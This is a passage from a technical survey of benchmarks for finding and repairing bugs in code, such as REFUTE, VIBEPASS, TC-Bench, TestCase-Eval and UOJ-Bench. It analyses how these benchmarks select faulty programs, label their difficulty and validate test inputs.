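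This filter is also stricter than some benchmarks need. Removing programs whose bugs random tests would expose makes sense for REFUTE, because its models answer with code that prints an input, and some of them could run code before answering. There is less reason to remove them from a benchmark that asks a model only to judge a program by reading it. Trying 6,000 random lists would have exposed the bug in the largest-sum program, but that doesn't help a reviewer who reads the program without running it.

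Random tests catch a much larger share of ordinary wrong submissions. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) reports that official test suites, when rerun, caught 93.6% of a pool of submissions known to be wrong. Random tests, under the same cap as tests written by coding agents, caught about 83%, which is 10.9 percentage points less. This figure isn't directly comparable with REFUTE's 14%, because the problems and generators differ. But the gap is what one would expect if Sinha and colleagues' ranking had already removed most of the easily broken programs.

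Random search could still break some of the programs that remained in REFUTE. In a later experiment, Sinha and colleagues gave models both the faulty program and the correct one, and asked them to write a random search for an input on which the two disagree. DeepSeek-V3, an open model, found such inputs for 15.1% of the set. It could aim its generators at a suspicious part of the code, whereas Gemini wrote its generators without seeing the code. The filter removes bugs that blind search can find, but a search guided by even a partial reading of the program can find more.

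### Bugs that only hidden tests reveal

*InspectCoder* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) excluded the kind of program that REFUTE puts first. The group, from Zhejiang University and Alibaba, built a repair system in which a model operates a debugger, a tool for pausing a running program and inspecting its variables. To test the system, they had Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Max attempt problems from LiveCodeBench and from BigCodeBench, a set of practical Python tasks, and collected the faulty solutions.

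They removed syntax errors but kept crashes, which sets their collection apart from VIBEPASS and REFUTE. They then discarded every bug triggered only by private tests, which a programmer working on the problem can't see. They reasoned that such tests are not available in real development. The choice also suits their system, which needs a failing test to start its investigation.

For LiveCodeBench, this means that every remaining program fails at least one public test, so anyone who runs those tests will have an input that proves the program wrong. The largest-sum program would not qualify if the only public test were [4, −1, 2], because its output for that input is correct.

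Wang and colleagues lost few programs this way. Qwen2.5-Max solved 36.2% of the 279 LiveCodeBench problems, which left 178 wrong programs, and they kept 151. They therefore removed at most 27 programs, or 15% of the failures, for having syntax errors or bugs that only private tests reveal. BigCodeBench does not separate public tests from private ones, so the rule about private tests could not affect the 607 programs they took from it.

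That 15% is also an upper limit on the share of this model's failures that passed every visible test. A builder who wanted only such programs would have had at most 27 to choose from, out of 279 problems. VIBEPASS does not require its programs to pass every visible test either. Bansal and colleagues describe their bugs as ones that pass trivial tests, but their filters use the pass rate over all official tests, and none of the steps they list checks the visible examples separately. A VIBEPASS program could therefore fail an example that the model being tested can read in the problem statement.

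## Choosing bugs that differ from one another

Among a hundred wrong programs for one contest problem, some usually share the same bug. Suppose 90 have one easy bug and each of the other ten has its own rare bug. Tests that expose only the easy bug catch 90% of the programs but find only one of the eleven bugs. A benchmark that samples programs from a site's submission log has the same imbalance. Yang and colleagues sampled this way for TestCase-Eval, collecting an average of 237 wrong programs per problem.

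Models repeat mistakes too. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 models write programs for 224 contest problems and kept those that passed three basic tests. If two programs fail $F_i$ and $F_j$ of $T$ tests for unrelated reasons, they should share about $F_iF_j/T$ failures. For example, two programs that each fail 5 of 20 tests should share about 1.25. On average, 65.9% of the pairs for each problem shared significantly more failures than the formula predicts on ordinary tests, and about 72% did on edge cases, such as maximum-size inputs. Programs by the same model overlapped most. The formula treats all tests as equally hard, so some of the overlap may come from difficult tests that many programs fail for different reasons.

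Experts would take far too long to sort thousands of programs by the kind of mistake they contain, so benchmark builders compare failure vectors, which record the tests each program fails. If two programs fail exactly the same tests, the builder assumes they have much the same bug and keeps only one.

### The tie-break in VIBEPASS

The Hamming distance between two failure vectors is the number of tests on which they disagree. For VIBEPASS, Bansal and colleagues ranked programs by pass rate and used this distance to break ties, preferring the programs whose failure vectors differed most.

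Here are three invented programs that each pass seven of ten tests:

| Program | Failure vector | Tests failed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0000000111 | 8, 9, 10 |
| B | 0000001011 | 7, 9, 10 |
| C | 1100000100 | 1, 2, 8 |

A and B disagree only on tests 7 and 8, so their distance is 2. The distance is 4 between A and C, and 6 between B and C. A builder with room for two programs would keep B and C, which share no failed tests. When two programs each fail $k$ tests and share $s$ of those failures, their distance is $2(k-s)$, so the tie-break amounts to choosing programs with the fewest shared failures.

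The rule applies only to programs with the same pass rate. A fourth program that failed only tests 9 and 10 would rank above the other three because its pass rate is higher, even though it might have the same bug as A or B. VIBEPASS keeps at most four candidates per problem, and if a problem has four or fewer to begin with, none of the steps that Bansal and colleagues list removes programs with identical vectors.

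### The matrix behind TC-Bench

Luo and colleagues made variety the main criterion for TC-Bench. For each problem, they stacked the failure vectors into a matrix with a row for each wrong program and a column for each official test.

They then filtered the matrices. They dropped any problem where every program failed the same test, giving a column of ones, because a test writer could get a perfect score by finding that one test. This removed about 5% of the problems. They also dropped any program that failed more than 80% of the tests, since such programs typically pass the public examples and almost nothing else. This removed 13% of the programs. Finally, they required each remaining matrix to have a rank of at least 5.

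The rank of a matrix is the largest number of rows that are linearly independent, meaning that no row is a sum of multiples of the others. In the paper's example, three programs have the vectors [0,0,1], [0,1,1] and [0,1,0]. The rank is 2 because the middle vector is the sum of the other two. Any two of these vectors form a row basis, a set of independent rows that can be combined to produce all the others. Luo and colleagues treat the rank as the number of independent error patterns and keep that many programs for each problem.

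The rank also limits how many tests are needed to catch every wrong program in the matrix. A matrix has as many independent columns as independent rows, so a matrix of rank $r$ has $r$ columns that combine to give all the others. If a program passed the $r$ tests for those columns, its row would have zeros there and therefore zeros everywhere. But every wrong program fails at least one official test, so it must fail at least one of these $r$ tests. In the small example, tests 2 and 3 are enough.

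A matrix can't have a higher rank than its number of columns. A problem with only four official tests therefore never qualifies for TC-Bench, however many different bugs its programs contain.

### Searching for the most varied basis

Most matrices have many possible bases, and some contain programs with very similar failures. To choose between them, Luo and colleagues use Jaccard similarity, the number of tests that both programs fail divided by the number that at least one of them fails:

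$$J(\mathbf{r}_i,\mathbf{r}_j)=\frac{\text{tests that both programs fail}}{\text{tests that at least one of them fails}}$$

In the VIBEPASS example, of the four tests that A or B fails, both fail two, so their similarity is 0.5. B and C have a similarity of 0. Jaccard similarity ignores tests that both programs pass, which suits programs with different pass rates. A program that fails eight of ten tests has a large Hamming distance from most programs that are nearly correct, just because it fails so often.

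The aim is to find a basis $\mathcal{I}$ with the lowest average similarity over all its pairs:

$$\min_{\mathcal{I}} F(\mathcal{I})=\frac{1}{\binom{|\mathcal{I}|}{2}}\sum_{i<j}J(\mathbf{r}_i,\mathbf{r}_j)$$

Finding the best basis is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. Luo and colleagues therefore wrote WrongSelect, a search that starts with a random basis and improves it by swapping one program at a time. On the three vectors above, it could run as follows:

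1. The search starts with [0,0,1] and [0,1,1]. They share one of two failed tests, so $F = 0.5$. The only program outside the basis is [0,1,0].
2. Replacing [0,0,1] with [0,1,0] gives another basis, but $F$ is still 0.5.
3. Replacing [0,1,1] with [0,1,0] leaves [0,0,1] and [0,1,0], which share no failures, so $F = 0$. The search makes this swap.
4. No further swap can lower $F$, so the search stops.

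On a larger matrix, the search can stop at a basis that no single swap improves, even though a better one exists. WrongSelect therefore restarts from up to 1,000 random bases and keeps the best result.

Luo and colleagues report these numbers at each stage:

| Stage | Problems | Wrong programs |
|---|---|---|
| Results available for every official test | 1,763 | 554,056 |
| C++ programs with a "wrong answer" verdict | 1,698 | 282,458 |
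| After filtering the matrices | 1,133 | 33,846 |
| After WrongSelect | 1,133 | 13,400 |
| Finished benchmark | 877 | 9,347 |

The finished set contains 1.7% of the original programs, or about 11 per problem. The restriction to C++ wrong answers removed almost half of the programs and had nothing to do with variety. The next step is harder to follow because it removed 88% of the remaining programs, far more than the 13% that failed too many tests. The rank requirement accounts for some of the difference. Luo and colleagues may also have merged identical rows at this point, but they don't say so.

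### Whether selection changes scores

Luo and colleagues score a test writer by the share of wrong programs it catches, averaged over all problems. A wrong program counts as caught if it gives a wrong answer, crashes or runs out of time on at least one valid test. The best result among 13 models and five test-writing methods was 62.96%, from Claude Sonnet 4 using the HardTests method. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

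Claude Sonnet 4 was tested on 100 randomly chosen problems, in its thinking mode and with a method taken from LiveCodeBench. It caught nearly all of the wrong programs in the full, unfiltered set but just over half of those in TC-Bench.

It is less clear which part of the procedure is responsible. The comparison tests three steps together: removing programs that fail almost every test, removing repetition and minimising similarity. Luo and colleagues don't report results for a random sample of the same size from the filtered programs, which would have helped to separate these effects. Minimising similarity also tends to favour programs that fail few tests, because their failures have fewer chances to overlap. In the worked example, WrongSelect replaced a program that fails two tests with one that fails a single test. Programs that fail fewer tests are harder to catch, so part of the lower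 score may reflect harder bugs rather than more varied ones.

A change in scores matters most if it changes which method looks best. Luo and colleagues argue that an unfiltered set can make a mediocre method look as good as a strong one. Two other methods also scored much lower on TC-Bench, but Luo and colleagues don't report any change in the methods' order. In another experiment, they increased the number of generated tests from one to five times the problem's rank, and the order hardly changed. That experiment used the same wrong programs throughout, so it can't show how the choice of programs affects the order.

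Better evidence comes from mutation testing, an older technique in which researchers make small changes to a correct program and count how many of the altered versions, called mutants, a set of tests detects. *Assessing and Improving the Mutation Testing Practice of PIT* (2016) cites estimates that only 9–10% of the mutants from a Java tool, and 1% of those from a C tool, contribute to the testing process. *Freeing Testers from Polluting Test Objectives* (2017) describes studies in which methods for reducing the number of mutants scored well on all mutants but poorly when researchers excluded the redundant ones. Redundant bugs can therefore distort a comparison of methods, at least when the bugs are planted.

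### Eight programs for one problem

Luo and colleagues illustrate their method with a problem called "Sliding Window". The program receives a list of up to a million numbers and a window size, and must print the smallest and largest number in the window at each position. The usual solution keeps a queue of the numbers that could still be the smallest or largest. WrongSelect reduced 96 wrong programs to eight:

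| Program | Failure vector | Mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0000000110 | The array for the queue is too small |
| 2 | 1111001111 | It reads each answer before adding the current number |
| 3 | 0000001000 | The array for the input is too small |
| 4 | 0001001011 | An extra comparison keeps needed numbers out of the queue |
| 5 | 0001000010 | It resets the start of the queue at every step |
| 6 | 0000010101 | A lookup table has 18 columns instead of 20 |
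| 7 | 0000000100 | The same kind of table has 19 columns instead of 20 |
| 8 | 1100000000 | It mishandles the first number |

The set covers a good range of mistakes. But program 2 is hardly near-correct, since it fails eight of the ten tests. It stays in the set because the filter removes only programs that fail more than 80% of the tests.

Programs 6 and 7 make essentially the same mistake. A table with 18 columns works for windows shorter than $2^{18}$, or 262,144 numbers, and one with 19 columns works for windows up to twice as long. But their vectors are independent, so WrongSelect counts them as two error patterns. Luo and colleagues consider it useful to keep such variants, because a test writer who produces fairly large inputs but not the largest can earn partial credit. When they had Claude write 40 tests for this problem, the tests caught every program except 6 and 7.

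Mutation testing removes redundancy differently. *Cerebro* (2021) defines subsuming mutants as the smallest set such that any tests that expose all of them also expose every other mutant that tests can expose. By this standard, half of the eight programs are redundant on the official tests. Program 7 fails only test 8, and programs 1, 2 and 6 also fail it, so any official test that catches program 7 catches them too. Program 4 fails every test that program 3 fails, so it is also redundant. That leaves programs 3, 5, 7 and 8. Four tests (1, 4, 7 and 8) catch all eight programs, although the rank allows for as many as eight tests. Claude's tests caught three of the four remaining programs and six of all eight, so they would still have scored 75%.

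A basis can also leave out programs that the subsumption rule would keep. Suppose there are four tests and six programs, each failing a different pair of tests. The rank is 4, so a basis might contain the programs that fail tests 1 and 2, 1 and 3, 2 and 3, and 1 and 4. Tests 1 and 2 catch all four, but they miss the excluded program that fails tests 3 and 4. WrongSelect can't avoid this problem, because every basis in this example has the same structure and average similarity. Tests that catch every program in a basis can therefore still miss programs in the original pool.

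The subsumption rule would keep all six programs, but the set would be larger. According to *A Theoretical Framework for Understanding Mutation-Based Testing Methods* (2016), the smallest set for $n$ tests can have up to $\binom{n}{\lfloor n/2\rfloor}$ members. For ten tests that is 252, whereas a basis has at most ten.

### When vectors and bugs don't match

Different bugs can produce the same failure vector. The largest-sum program fails on all-negative lists because it starts `best` at 0. Suppose somebody corrects that line but changes another:

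```python
best = numbers[0]
current = 0
for x in numbers:
    current = max(0, current + x)
    best = max(best, current)
```

This version also returns 0 for an all-negative list, because `current` never drops below 0, and it is correct for every other list. The two programs give the same output for every valid input, so no set of tests can distinguish them, even though they need different repairs.

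Luo and colleagues looked for this problem in a group of "Sliding Window" programs with the vector 0001001110 and concluded that they all had the same root cause, a faulty comparison that stops the program from removing invalid numbers. But the five code excerpts they print contain four different mistakes. Two programs compare the new number with the wrong end of the queue. One subtracts 1 where it should add 1, another checks the wrong end of the queue for expired entries, and another uses a number's value where it needs its position. Treating these as one bug makes sense when the task is to write tests, since the same official tests catch them all, but it would remove three distinct tasks from a repair benchmark.

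We can learn even less about causes by adding vectors. Luo and colleagues argue that the programs WrongSelect left out contain combinations of the errors it kept. One of their examples has a single off-by-one error, but its vector, 1101001011, is the sum of the vectors for programs 4 and 8. They interpret this as a mixture of program 8's problem at the start of the list and program 4's problem maintaining the queue.

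By the same arithmetic, the vector 0001001110 is the sum of those for programs 3, 5 and 7. Two of those programs have an array or table that is too small, a mistake unrelated to a faulty comparison. The eight vectors can be combined to give any vector that has the same result for tests 1 and 2 and a pass on test 5, so almost any mistake would look like a mixture of the eight.

Nogueira and colleagues had the same difficulty and inspected failing programs by hand, because test results alone don't identify the fault. They found that programs with different failure patterns often had the same root cause.

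The vector also depends on which tests the builder has. *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests* (2026) describes a program that should copy one list into another but instead makes both names refer to the same list, so a later change to one also changes the other. To expose the bug, a test has to copy a list, change one of the two and then query the other. The program passed all 16 tests in a generated set, none of which combined these steps, but failed four of the eight official tests. A builder with only the generated tests would have recorded 16 zeros and judged the program correct.

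## Pass rate as a label of difficulty

Benchmark builders often label how hard a bug is by the share of tests the program passes. A program that fails one test in 20 seems likely to contain a subtler mistake than one that fails half, and builders can apply the label without reading the code. But the pass rate depends on the tests as well as the program, so the same bug can be "hard" under one set of tests and "easy" under another.

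### The labels in use

VIBEPASS has three labels based on the pass rate:

| Label | Share of the 173 programs | Pass rate on the official tests |
|---|---|---|
| Near-correct | 31% | At least 80% |
| Medium-correct | 27% | Between 40% and 80% |
| Near-incorrect | 35% | At most 40% |

The shares add up to 93%, which leaves about 12 programs without a label. They also conflict with the stated first quartile of 43%. If the quartile is right, at most a quarter of the programs can have pass rates below 43%, so 35% can't be at or below 40%. If the near-correct share is also right, at least 44% of the programs belong in the middle group, not 27%. The median of 71%, which Bansal and colleagues repeat in their online summary, is compatible with both sets of figures. The dataset is public, so a recount could show which figures are wrong.

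VIBEPASS also includes the contest sites' difficulty labels for its problems, but 98% are "medium" or "hard", so the labels separate very few programs from the rest.

Codeforces verdicts give only the first failed test, so Yang and colleagues couldn't calculate pass rates for TestCase-Eval. Instead, they sorted the wrong programs for each problem by the number of the first test each one failed. They labelled the 40% that failed earliest Easy, the next 30% Medium and the last 30% Hard.

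This makes the label relative to the problem. Codeforces problems have from a dozen to more than 200 tests, so a first failure on test 10 could be labelled Hard for one problem and Easy for another. Programs that fail on the same test can also get different labels. If 90 of 100 wrong programs fail on test 2, a strict 40/30/30 split has to put 40 of them in Easy, 30 in Medium and 20 in Hard. The test number is also a coarse measure, because in 439 of the 500 problems each test contains many separate cases. A program that fails on test 2 may have first gone wrong on case 1 or on case 1,000.

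UOJ-Bench has an Easy level for overt errors and a Hard level for covert ones. The Easy programs earned a partial score of at least 60 from the judge. The Hard level needs no score cutoff, but its label still depends on the tests, because each successful hack adds an input that will expose the same mistake in later programs.

### One bug, several labels

The largest-sum program starts `best` at 0 and fails only when every number in the list is negative. Depending on where the setters put all-negative lists among 20 official tests, it can receive any of these labels:

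| All-negative tests | Pass rate | VIBEPASS label | First failure | UOJ-Bench label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 20 only | 95% | Near-correct | Test 20 | Overt |
| Test 2 only | 95% | Near-correct | Test 2 | Overt |
| The ten even-numbered tests | 50% | Medium-correct | Test 2 | Overt |
| Tests 6 to 20 | 25% | Near-incorrect | Test 6 | Overt |
| None | 100% | None, since the judge accepts it | None | Covert, once somebody hacks it |

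Every row has the same program and the same one-line repair. Moving the only all-negative test from position 20 to position 2 leaves the pass rate unchanged but could change the program's difficulty from Hard to Easy in TestCase-Eval.

Xu and colleagues note that setters design tests to expose common errors. A setter who expects people to start `best` at 0 may include several all-negative lists, which would lower the pass rate of a program that makes this mistake. An equally simple mistake that no setter thought of would leave the pass rate high. The pass rate therefore partly measures how well the setters anticipated a mistake.

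Random tests avoid this problem but introduce another, because the pass rate depends on the length of the lists. A random list of ten numbers exposes the bug one time in 1,024, while a random list of three exposes it one time in eight. The same program would therefore pass 99.9% of the longer lists on average, but only 87.5% of the shorter ones.

These figures measure how hard the bug is to find by trying inputs without looking at the code. A reader who notices the line `best = 0` and asks when the answer could be below zero needs only one attempt. The line is also no harder to fix when few inputs expose the bug.

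Rarity does sometimes make a bug harder for a reader. Xu and colleagues describe a program that Google's Gemini 3 Pro failed to break in 100 attempts. The program simplifies a graph by merging several connections into one and storing the new weight as a fraction. It keeps only the remainder of each number after division by 998,244,353, and it doesn't handle a denominator whose remainder is 0. If the remainders were spread evenly, a given denominator would have about a one-in-a-billion chance of causing the error. A tester who notices the missing check must still construct a graph whose weights combine to give a denominator with remainder 0, whereas three negative numbers are enough to break the largest-sum program.

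### Blind tests and tests based on the code

MBPP+Fix and its Hard version allow a comparison between programs with low and high pass rates. Prasad and colleagues had models write tests in two ways, either from the problem description alone or after reading the faulty program. They also measured how often the models could repair the programs, with and without these tests. The results for Qwen2.5 Coder 32B, the largest model they tested for repair, are:

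| | MBPP+Fix | MBPP+Fix (Hard) |
|---|---|---|
| Average pass rate before repair | 24.2% | 74.8% |
| Bugs exposed by a test written without the code | 54.6% | 25.3% |
| Bugs exposed by a test written after reading the code | 66.9% | 52.0% |
| Repaired without tests | 39.1% | 32.9% |
| Repaired with tests written without the code | 49.5% | 22.9% |
| Repaired with tests written after reading the code | 50.8% | 40.6% |

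The high pass rates in the Hard version made blind tests less than half as effective as in the ordinary version. Reading the code added 27 percentage points in the Hard version, compared with 12 in the ordinary one. This fits the largest-sum example, where the bug is hard to hit by chance but easier to expose after seeing the suspicious line.

In the Hard version, the programs fail 25.2% of the official tests, and blind tests exposed the bugs at about the same rate. The match may be partly luck, because in the ordinary version the programs fail 75.8% of the official tests, but blind tests exposed only 54.6% of the bugs.

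The pass rate made less difference to repair without tests, where the score fell by only six points. For Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smaller models, the score rose slightly, from 10.2% to 11.2%. The largest fall came when the repairing model relied on blind tests. In Prasad and colleagues' procedure, a program that passes all the generated tests counts as correct and the repair stops. A buggy program that is right on most inputs is more likely to pass them all, which helps to explain why blind tests were worse than no tests in the Hard version.

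The two versions differ in more than pass rate. They contain different faulty programs, and the Hard version covers only the 170 exercises for which some model wrote a partly correct solution. Still, the results suggest that a high pass rate makes a bug much harder to expose but only somewhat harder to fix.

### Late failures in TestCase-Eval

The labels in TestCase-Eval also seem to predict difficulty. All 19 models that Yang and colleagues tested exposed fewer Hard programs than Easy ones. The best model overall, Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B, succeeded on 52.7% of Easy programs, 42.5% of Medium ones and 33.2% of Hard ones.

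On a random sample of 20 problems, two human experts with Codeforces ratings of 2080 and 2237 exposed 95.0% of the Easy programs, 92.5% of the Medium and 91.8% of the Hard. Scores this high leave little room for a trend, but they show that strong human contestants can usually expose a program even when its first failure comes late.

The models' decline may have more to do with slow programs than with subtle mistakes. Unlike VIBEPASS and REFUTE, TestCase-Eval includes programs that exceed the time limit, and Qwen3-32B exposed only 21.2% of these, compared with 52.2% of programs that gave wrong answers. Exposing a slow program usually takes a large input, but models were prompted to write out a small one directly instead of writing code to generate it. Large inputs also tend to come late in a set of tests, which would put many slow programs in the Hard group.

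Yang and colleagues don't report how many slow programs each level contains, but a rough calculation shows that they could account for most of the decline. Suppose that every program either gives a wrong answer or runs out of time, and let $s$ be the share of slow programs at a given level. If a model exposes a share $W$ of wrong answers and $T$ of slow programs, its score at that level should be about

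$$(1-s)\,W + s\,T.$$

Setting $s$ to 0 for Easy, 31% for Medium and 61% for Hard reproduces Qwen3-32B's scores to within half a point. The same three shares also come close to the scores of quite different models:

| Model | Easy: calculated, actual | Medium: calculated, actual | Hard: calculated, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 49.1%, 49.4% | 39.0%, 38.0% | 29.2%, 30.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 42.0%, 42.9% | 35.5%, 34.3% | 29.1%, 30.3% |
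| Llama 3.1 70B | 36.5%, 37.9% | 33.8%, 33.5% | 31.1%, 30.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 35.8%, 35.7% | 33.3%, 31.9% | 30.9%, 33.3% |

The calculation leaves out crashes and memory errors, and it doesn't prove that slow programs are the cause. Wrong answers that fail late could also be hard in a way that happens to affect the same models most. Separate scores for wrong answers at each level would settle the question.

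The choice of level also affects which model looks best. Gemma 3 12B, a smaller Google model, was 17 points behind Qwen3-32B on Easy programs but 0.1 points ahead on Hard ones. A benchmark with only the Hard programs would have shown almost no difference between the two models.

### No clear trend in REFUTE

In REFUTE, Sinha and colleagues found no clear trend between models' success at finding counterexamples and the number of tests passed, the author's rating or the problem's difficulty rating. The length of the problem statement or program also did little to predict when DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini would succeed. They describe the first three measures as highly predictive of whether a model can write a correct solution, so their result suggests that finding a counterexample is difficult for different reasons.

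However, the scores were so low that a real trend could easily have gone unnoticed. With any one method, the two models broke between 4% and 10% of the programs. Sinha and colleagues compared five groups of about 65 programs each, so a typical run broke only three to six per group. Averaging over both models and several methods made the estimates steadier, but every run used the same programs, so a few unusually easy or hard ones could still hide a trend or create a false one.

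The same caution applies to the hacked programs. The two models succeeded on 4% of these (±1 percentage point), compared with an average of about 7% over the whole benchmark. This is weak evidence that covert errors are harder, because REFUTE contains only 42 programs with covert errors, by Xu and colleagues' count. A success rate of 4% is fewer than two of those programs per run, and 7% would be about three.

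### Overt and covert errors in UOJ-Bench

UOJ-Bench has far more covert errors, and its models were more successful.

| Model | Hacking, overt | Hacking, covert | Repair, overt | Repair, covert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.4% | 44.2% | 53.6% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning effort) | 50.7% | 36.9% | 43.8% | 38.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 31.1% | 20.2% | 20.2% | 9.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 7.3% | 5.6% | 3.6% | 3.7% |

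All eight models in Xu and colleagues' main comparison were worse at hacking programs with covert errors than those with overt errors, and all but Qwen3-Coder were also worse at repairing them. Xu and colleagues conclude that handling bugs in apparently correct code requires much stronger reasoning. Covertness probably contributes to the gap, but the overt and covert sets also differ in other ways.

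One difference is the share of slow programs. The published success rates imply that 332 of the 1,046 programs in the covert hacking set (32%) fail by running out of time, compared with about 20% in the pool behind the overt set. Slow programs were harder to hack, so this lowers the covert score slightly. If the covert set had the same share of slow programs as the overt pool, Gemini 3 Pro's score would rise from 44.2% to about 46%, still far below 61.4%.

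The size of the mistake may matter more. Every program in the overt set has a later version in which its author fixed the bug with a small edit. The covert hacking set has no such requirement, so it can include programs that need a new method. Repair is the fairer comparison because both repair sets require a small edit and have almost the same share of slow programs. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell by only 5 points on repair, compared with 17 on hacking. With 216 programs in the covert repair set, a 5-point gap for a single model could be due to chance.

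The gap may also be smaller in repair because a programmer who sees the faulty line can fix it without finding an input that exposes the bug. A tester has to find such an input, which is hard when there are few. The results for MBPP+Fix are consistent with this explanation. Among the covert errors, Xu and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro repaired 42 of the 216 programs in the repair set but failed to hack them. They suggest that a model may recognise a common flaw and apply the usual correction without working out an input that triggers it.

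Problem difficulty had a much larger effect than covertness. Among covert errors, Gemini 3 Pro hacked 87.9% of the programs for the easiest problems but only 31.4% for the hardest, which are comparable to the last problem in the International Olympiad in Informatics. This 56-point range is more than three times the gap between overt and covert errors. If the covert set also contains harder problems, part of that gap is due to difficulty rather than to the tests missing the bug. A fair comparison would use overt and covert errors in programs for the same problems.

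This result also conflicts with REFUTE, which found no clear trend with problem difficulty, though its very low scores may have hidden one. In UOJ-Bench, GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, hacked fewer programs as the problems got harder, but it repaired 53.3% of the programs for the hardest problems and 50.0% for the easiest. The 50.0% figure comes from only six programs.

### Close in behaviour or close in text

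"Nearly correct" can also mean that a small edit would make the program right. Pass rates measure closeness in behaviour, which is a different matter. Suppose somebody repairs the largest-sum program but accidentally adds one character to its last line:

```python
return -best
```

The program now gives the wrong answer for every list whose largest sum isn't 0. If none of the official tests has an answer of 0, the program's pass rate is 0%, even though deleting the minus sign would fix it.

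Programs with the same pass rate can also need very different repairs. For example, a program might add up every run of at most 100 numbers and print the largest total. It is correct for every list of 100 numbers or fewer, so it could pass 19 of 20 tests if most of the lists are short. Removing the limit would make it correct for all lists but far too slow, since a list of 100,000 numbers has about five billion runs. It needs a new algorithm, whereas the original largest-sum program could have the same 95% pass rate and need only a new starting value.

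A low pass rate can be a misleading label of difficulty. The programs in HumanEvalFix, which contain bugs planted by people, fail every test, yet Qwen2.5 Coder 32B repaired 88.6% of them with Prasad and colleagues' best method. It repaired only 45.3% of the programs in MBPP+Fix (Hard), which pass some tests. Prasad and colleagues suggest that the errors in HumanEvalFix are coarse, such as broken syntax or a reference to the wrong function. The two benchmarks also use different exercises, so the type of error may not explain the whole gap.

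VIBEPASS probably contains many small mistakes with large effects. It labels 32% of its bugs as missing edge cases, 28% as incorrect conditions, 27% as off-by-one errors and 8% as wrong algorithms. At least a quarter of the programs have pass rates of 43% or lower, so at most about a third of these low-scoring programs can have the wrong algorithm. The rest fail most of their tests because of a more local mistake, such as a wrong comparison or a loop that stops one step early.

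The size of the edit doesn't reliably predict difficulty either. Xu and colleagues required the faulty and fixed versions of each program in their repair sets to be at least 95% alike. When they raised the threshold to 98%, Gemini 3 Pro's repair score rose only from 53.6% to 55.6%. Even a one-character fix can require a model to understand the whole algorithm.

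## Checking that the wrong code is wrong and the reference is right

To show that a program is wrong, a benchmark relies on its validator, its reference solution and its way of comparing outputs. Each can fail, as the largest-sum problem shows:

| Fault | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The validator is too lax | The statement promises at least one number that is zero or more, but the validator doesn't check this | [−3, −1, −2] seems to expose a bug in a program that is correct |
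| The validator is too strict | The validator demands at least two numbers | It rejects [5], so a program that crashes on a single number looks correct |
| The reference is wrong | The reference also starts `best` at 0 | Both programs print 0 for [−3, −1, −2], and the bug stays hidden |
| The comparison is too strict | The problem asks for the position of any best run, but the judge accepts only one | A correct program looks wrong |

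A program labelled wrong can also stop failing. UOJ has upgraded its machines over the years, and some old submissions that used to run out of time now pass. Xu and colleagues therefore reran every candidate for UOJ-Bench and dropped those that no longer failed.

### Validators

Bansal and colleagues had GPT-5 mini write a validator for each VIBEPASS problem, a Python function that returns true or false for a proposed input. They discarded any function that rejected an official input and allowed up to three attempts. They obtained a working validator for 98.8% of the problems.

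This check catches validators that are too strict, because every official input should be valid. It can't catch ones that are too lax, since a function that always returned true would pass. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that their validators may not cover every implicit constraint. Numerical limits are easy to copy from a problem statement, and their example validator checks only the length of a list and the range of its numbers. A structural constraint, such as a graph having no cycles, takes more code to check and is easier to leave out.

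*CodeHacker* gives an example of each error from CodeContests+. In one Codeforces problem, memory blocks have sizes that are powers of two, starting with $2^0 = 1$. The validator rejected an exponent of 0, so no test could include a block of size 1. In another problem, the statement allows up to 2,000 people and at most 100,000 friendships, but the validator allowed a friendship between every pair, which is almost two million. A correct program fast enough for 100,000 friendships could exceed the time limit on such an input and look faulty. Bansal and colleagues' check would find the first error if an official input contained an exponent of 0, but it could never find the second.

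The researchers behind CodeHacker look for both kinds of error by having a model attack the validator:

1. The model writes a validator from the problem's constraints.
2. It then proposes an invalid input that the validator might accept and an unusual but valid input that the validator might reject.
3. If the validator gets either one wrong, the model rewrites it with the failed cases added to the prompt.
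4. The process stops after a fixed number of unsuccessful attacks in a row.

The procedure depends on the model correctly identifying valid inputs. If it misinterprets the problem statement, it can introduce errors into a correct validator. Some validators are also hard to write because they have to solve a difficult problem, such as checking whether a graph has a route that visits every point exactly once. Experts intervened in fewer than 5% of cases, mostly on hard problems, and people reviewed all the revised validators before the researchers used them in a benchmark.

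The researchers then ran the revised validators on the tests in existing datasets. They found that 28.6% of the tests in CodeContests broke their problem's rules, compared with 18.2% in TACO, 2.7% in HardTests and 0.3% in CodeContests+. Labels based on the CodeContests tests therefore partly reflect how programs behave on inputs they never had to handle.

There is some evidence that a validator written by a model can be reliable. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, a model wrote validators from the problem statements alone. Each had to accept every official input, as in VIBEPASS, and reject an empty one. A model from a different family, which could not see the validators, then constructed 354 illegal inputs with a broken format, such as missing or extra values, and 62 with the right format but a forbidden structure, such as a cycle in a tree. The validators rejected all 416. Bansal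 and colleagues don't report a similar test, which would show whether the VIBEPASS validators are as good.

In the same study, five coding agents wrote tests to look for bugs in programs that AtCoder had accepted. The researchers dropped 1,094 programs, more than the 906 they eventually confirmed as wrong, because a validator rejected every input that seemed to break them as illegal. The validator removed none of the findings from one agent, OpenAI's Codex, so the need for it depends heavily on which agent writes the tests.

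### Problems with several correct answers

VIBEPASS and REFUTE compare outputs directly, so they leave out problems with several correct answers. UOJ-Bench keeps these problems by using custom checkers, which are programs that test whether an output meets the problem's requirements. For example, if a problem asks for a graph with certain connections, the checker looks for those connections in the submitted graph.

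Counterexamples are also harder to find when a problem has several correct answers, because a tester needs an input on which the program's answer matches none of them, not just one on which it differs from the reference's answer.

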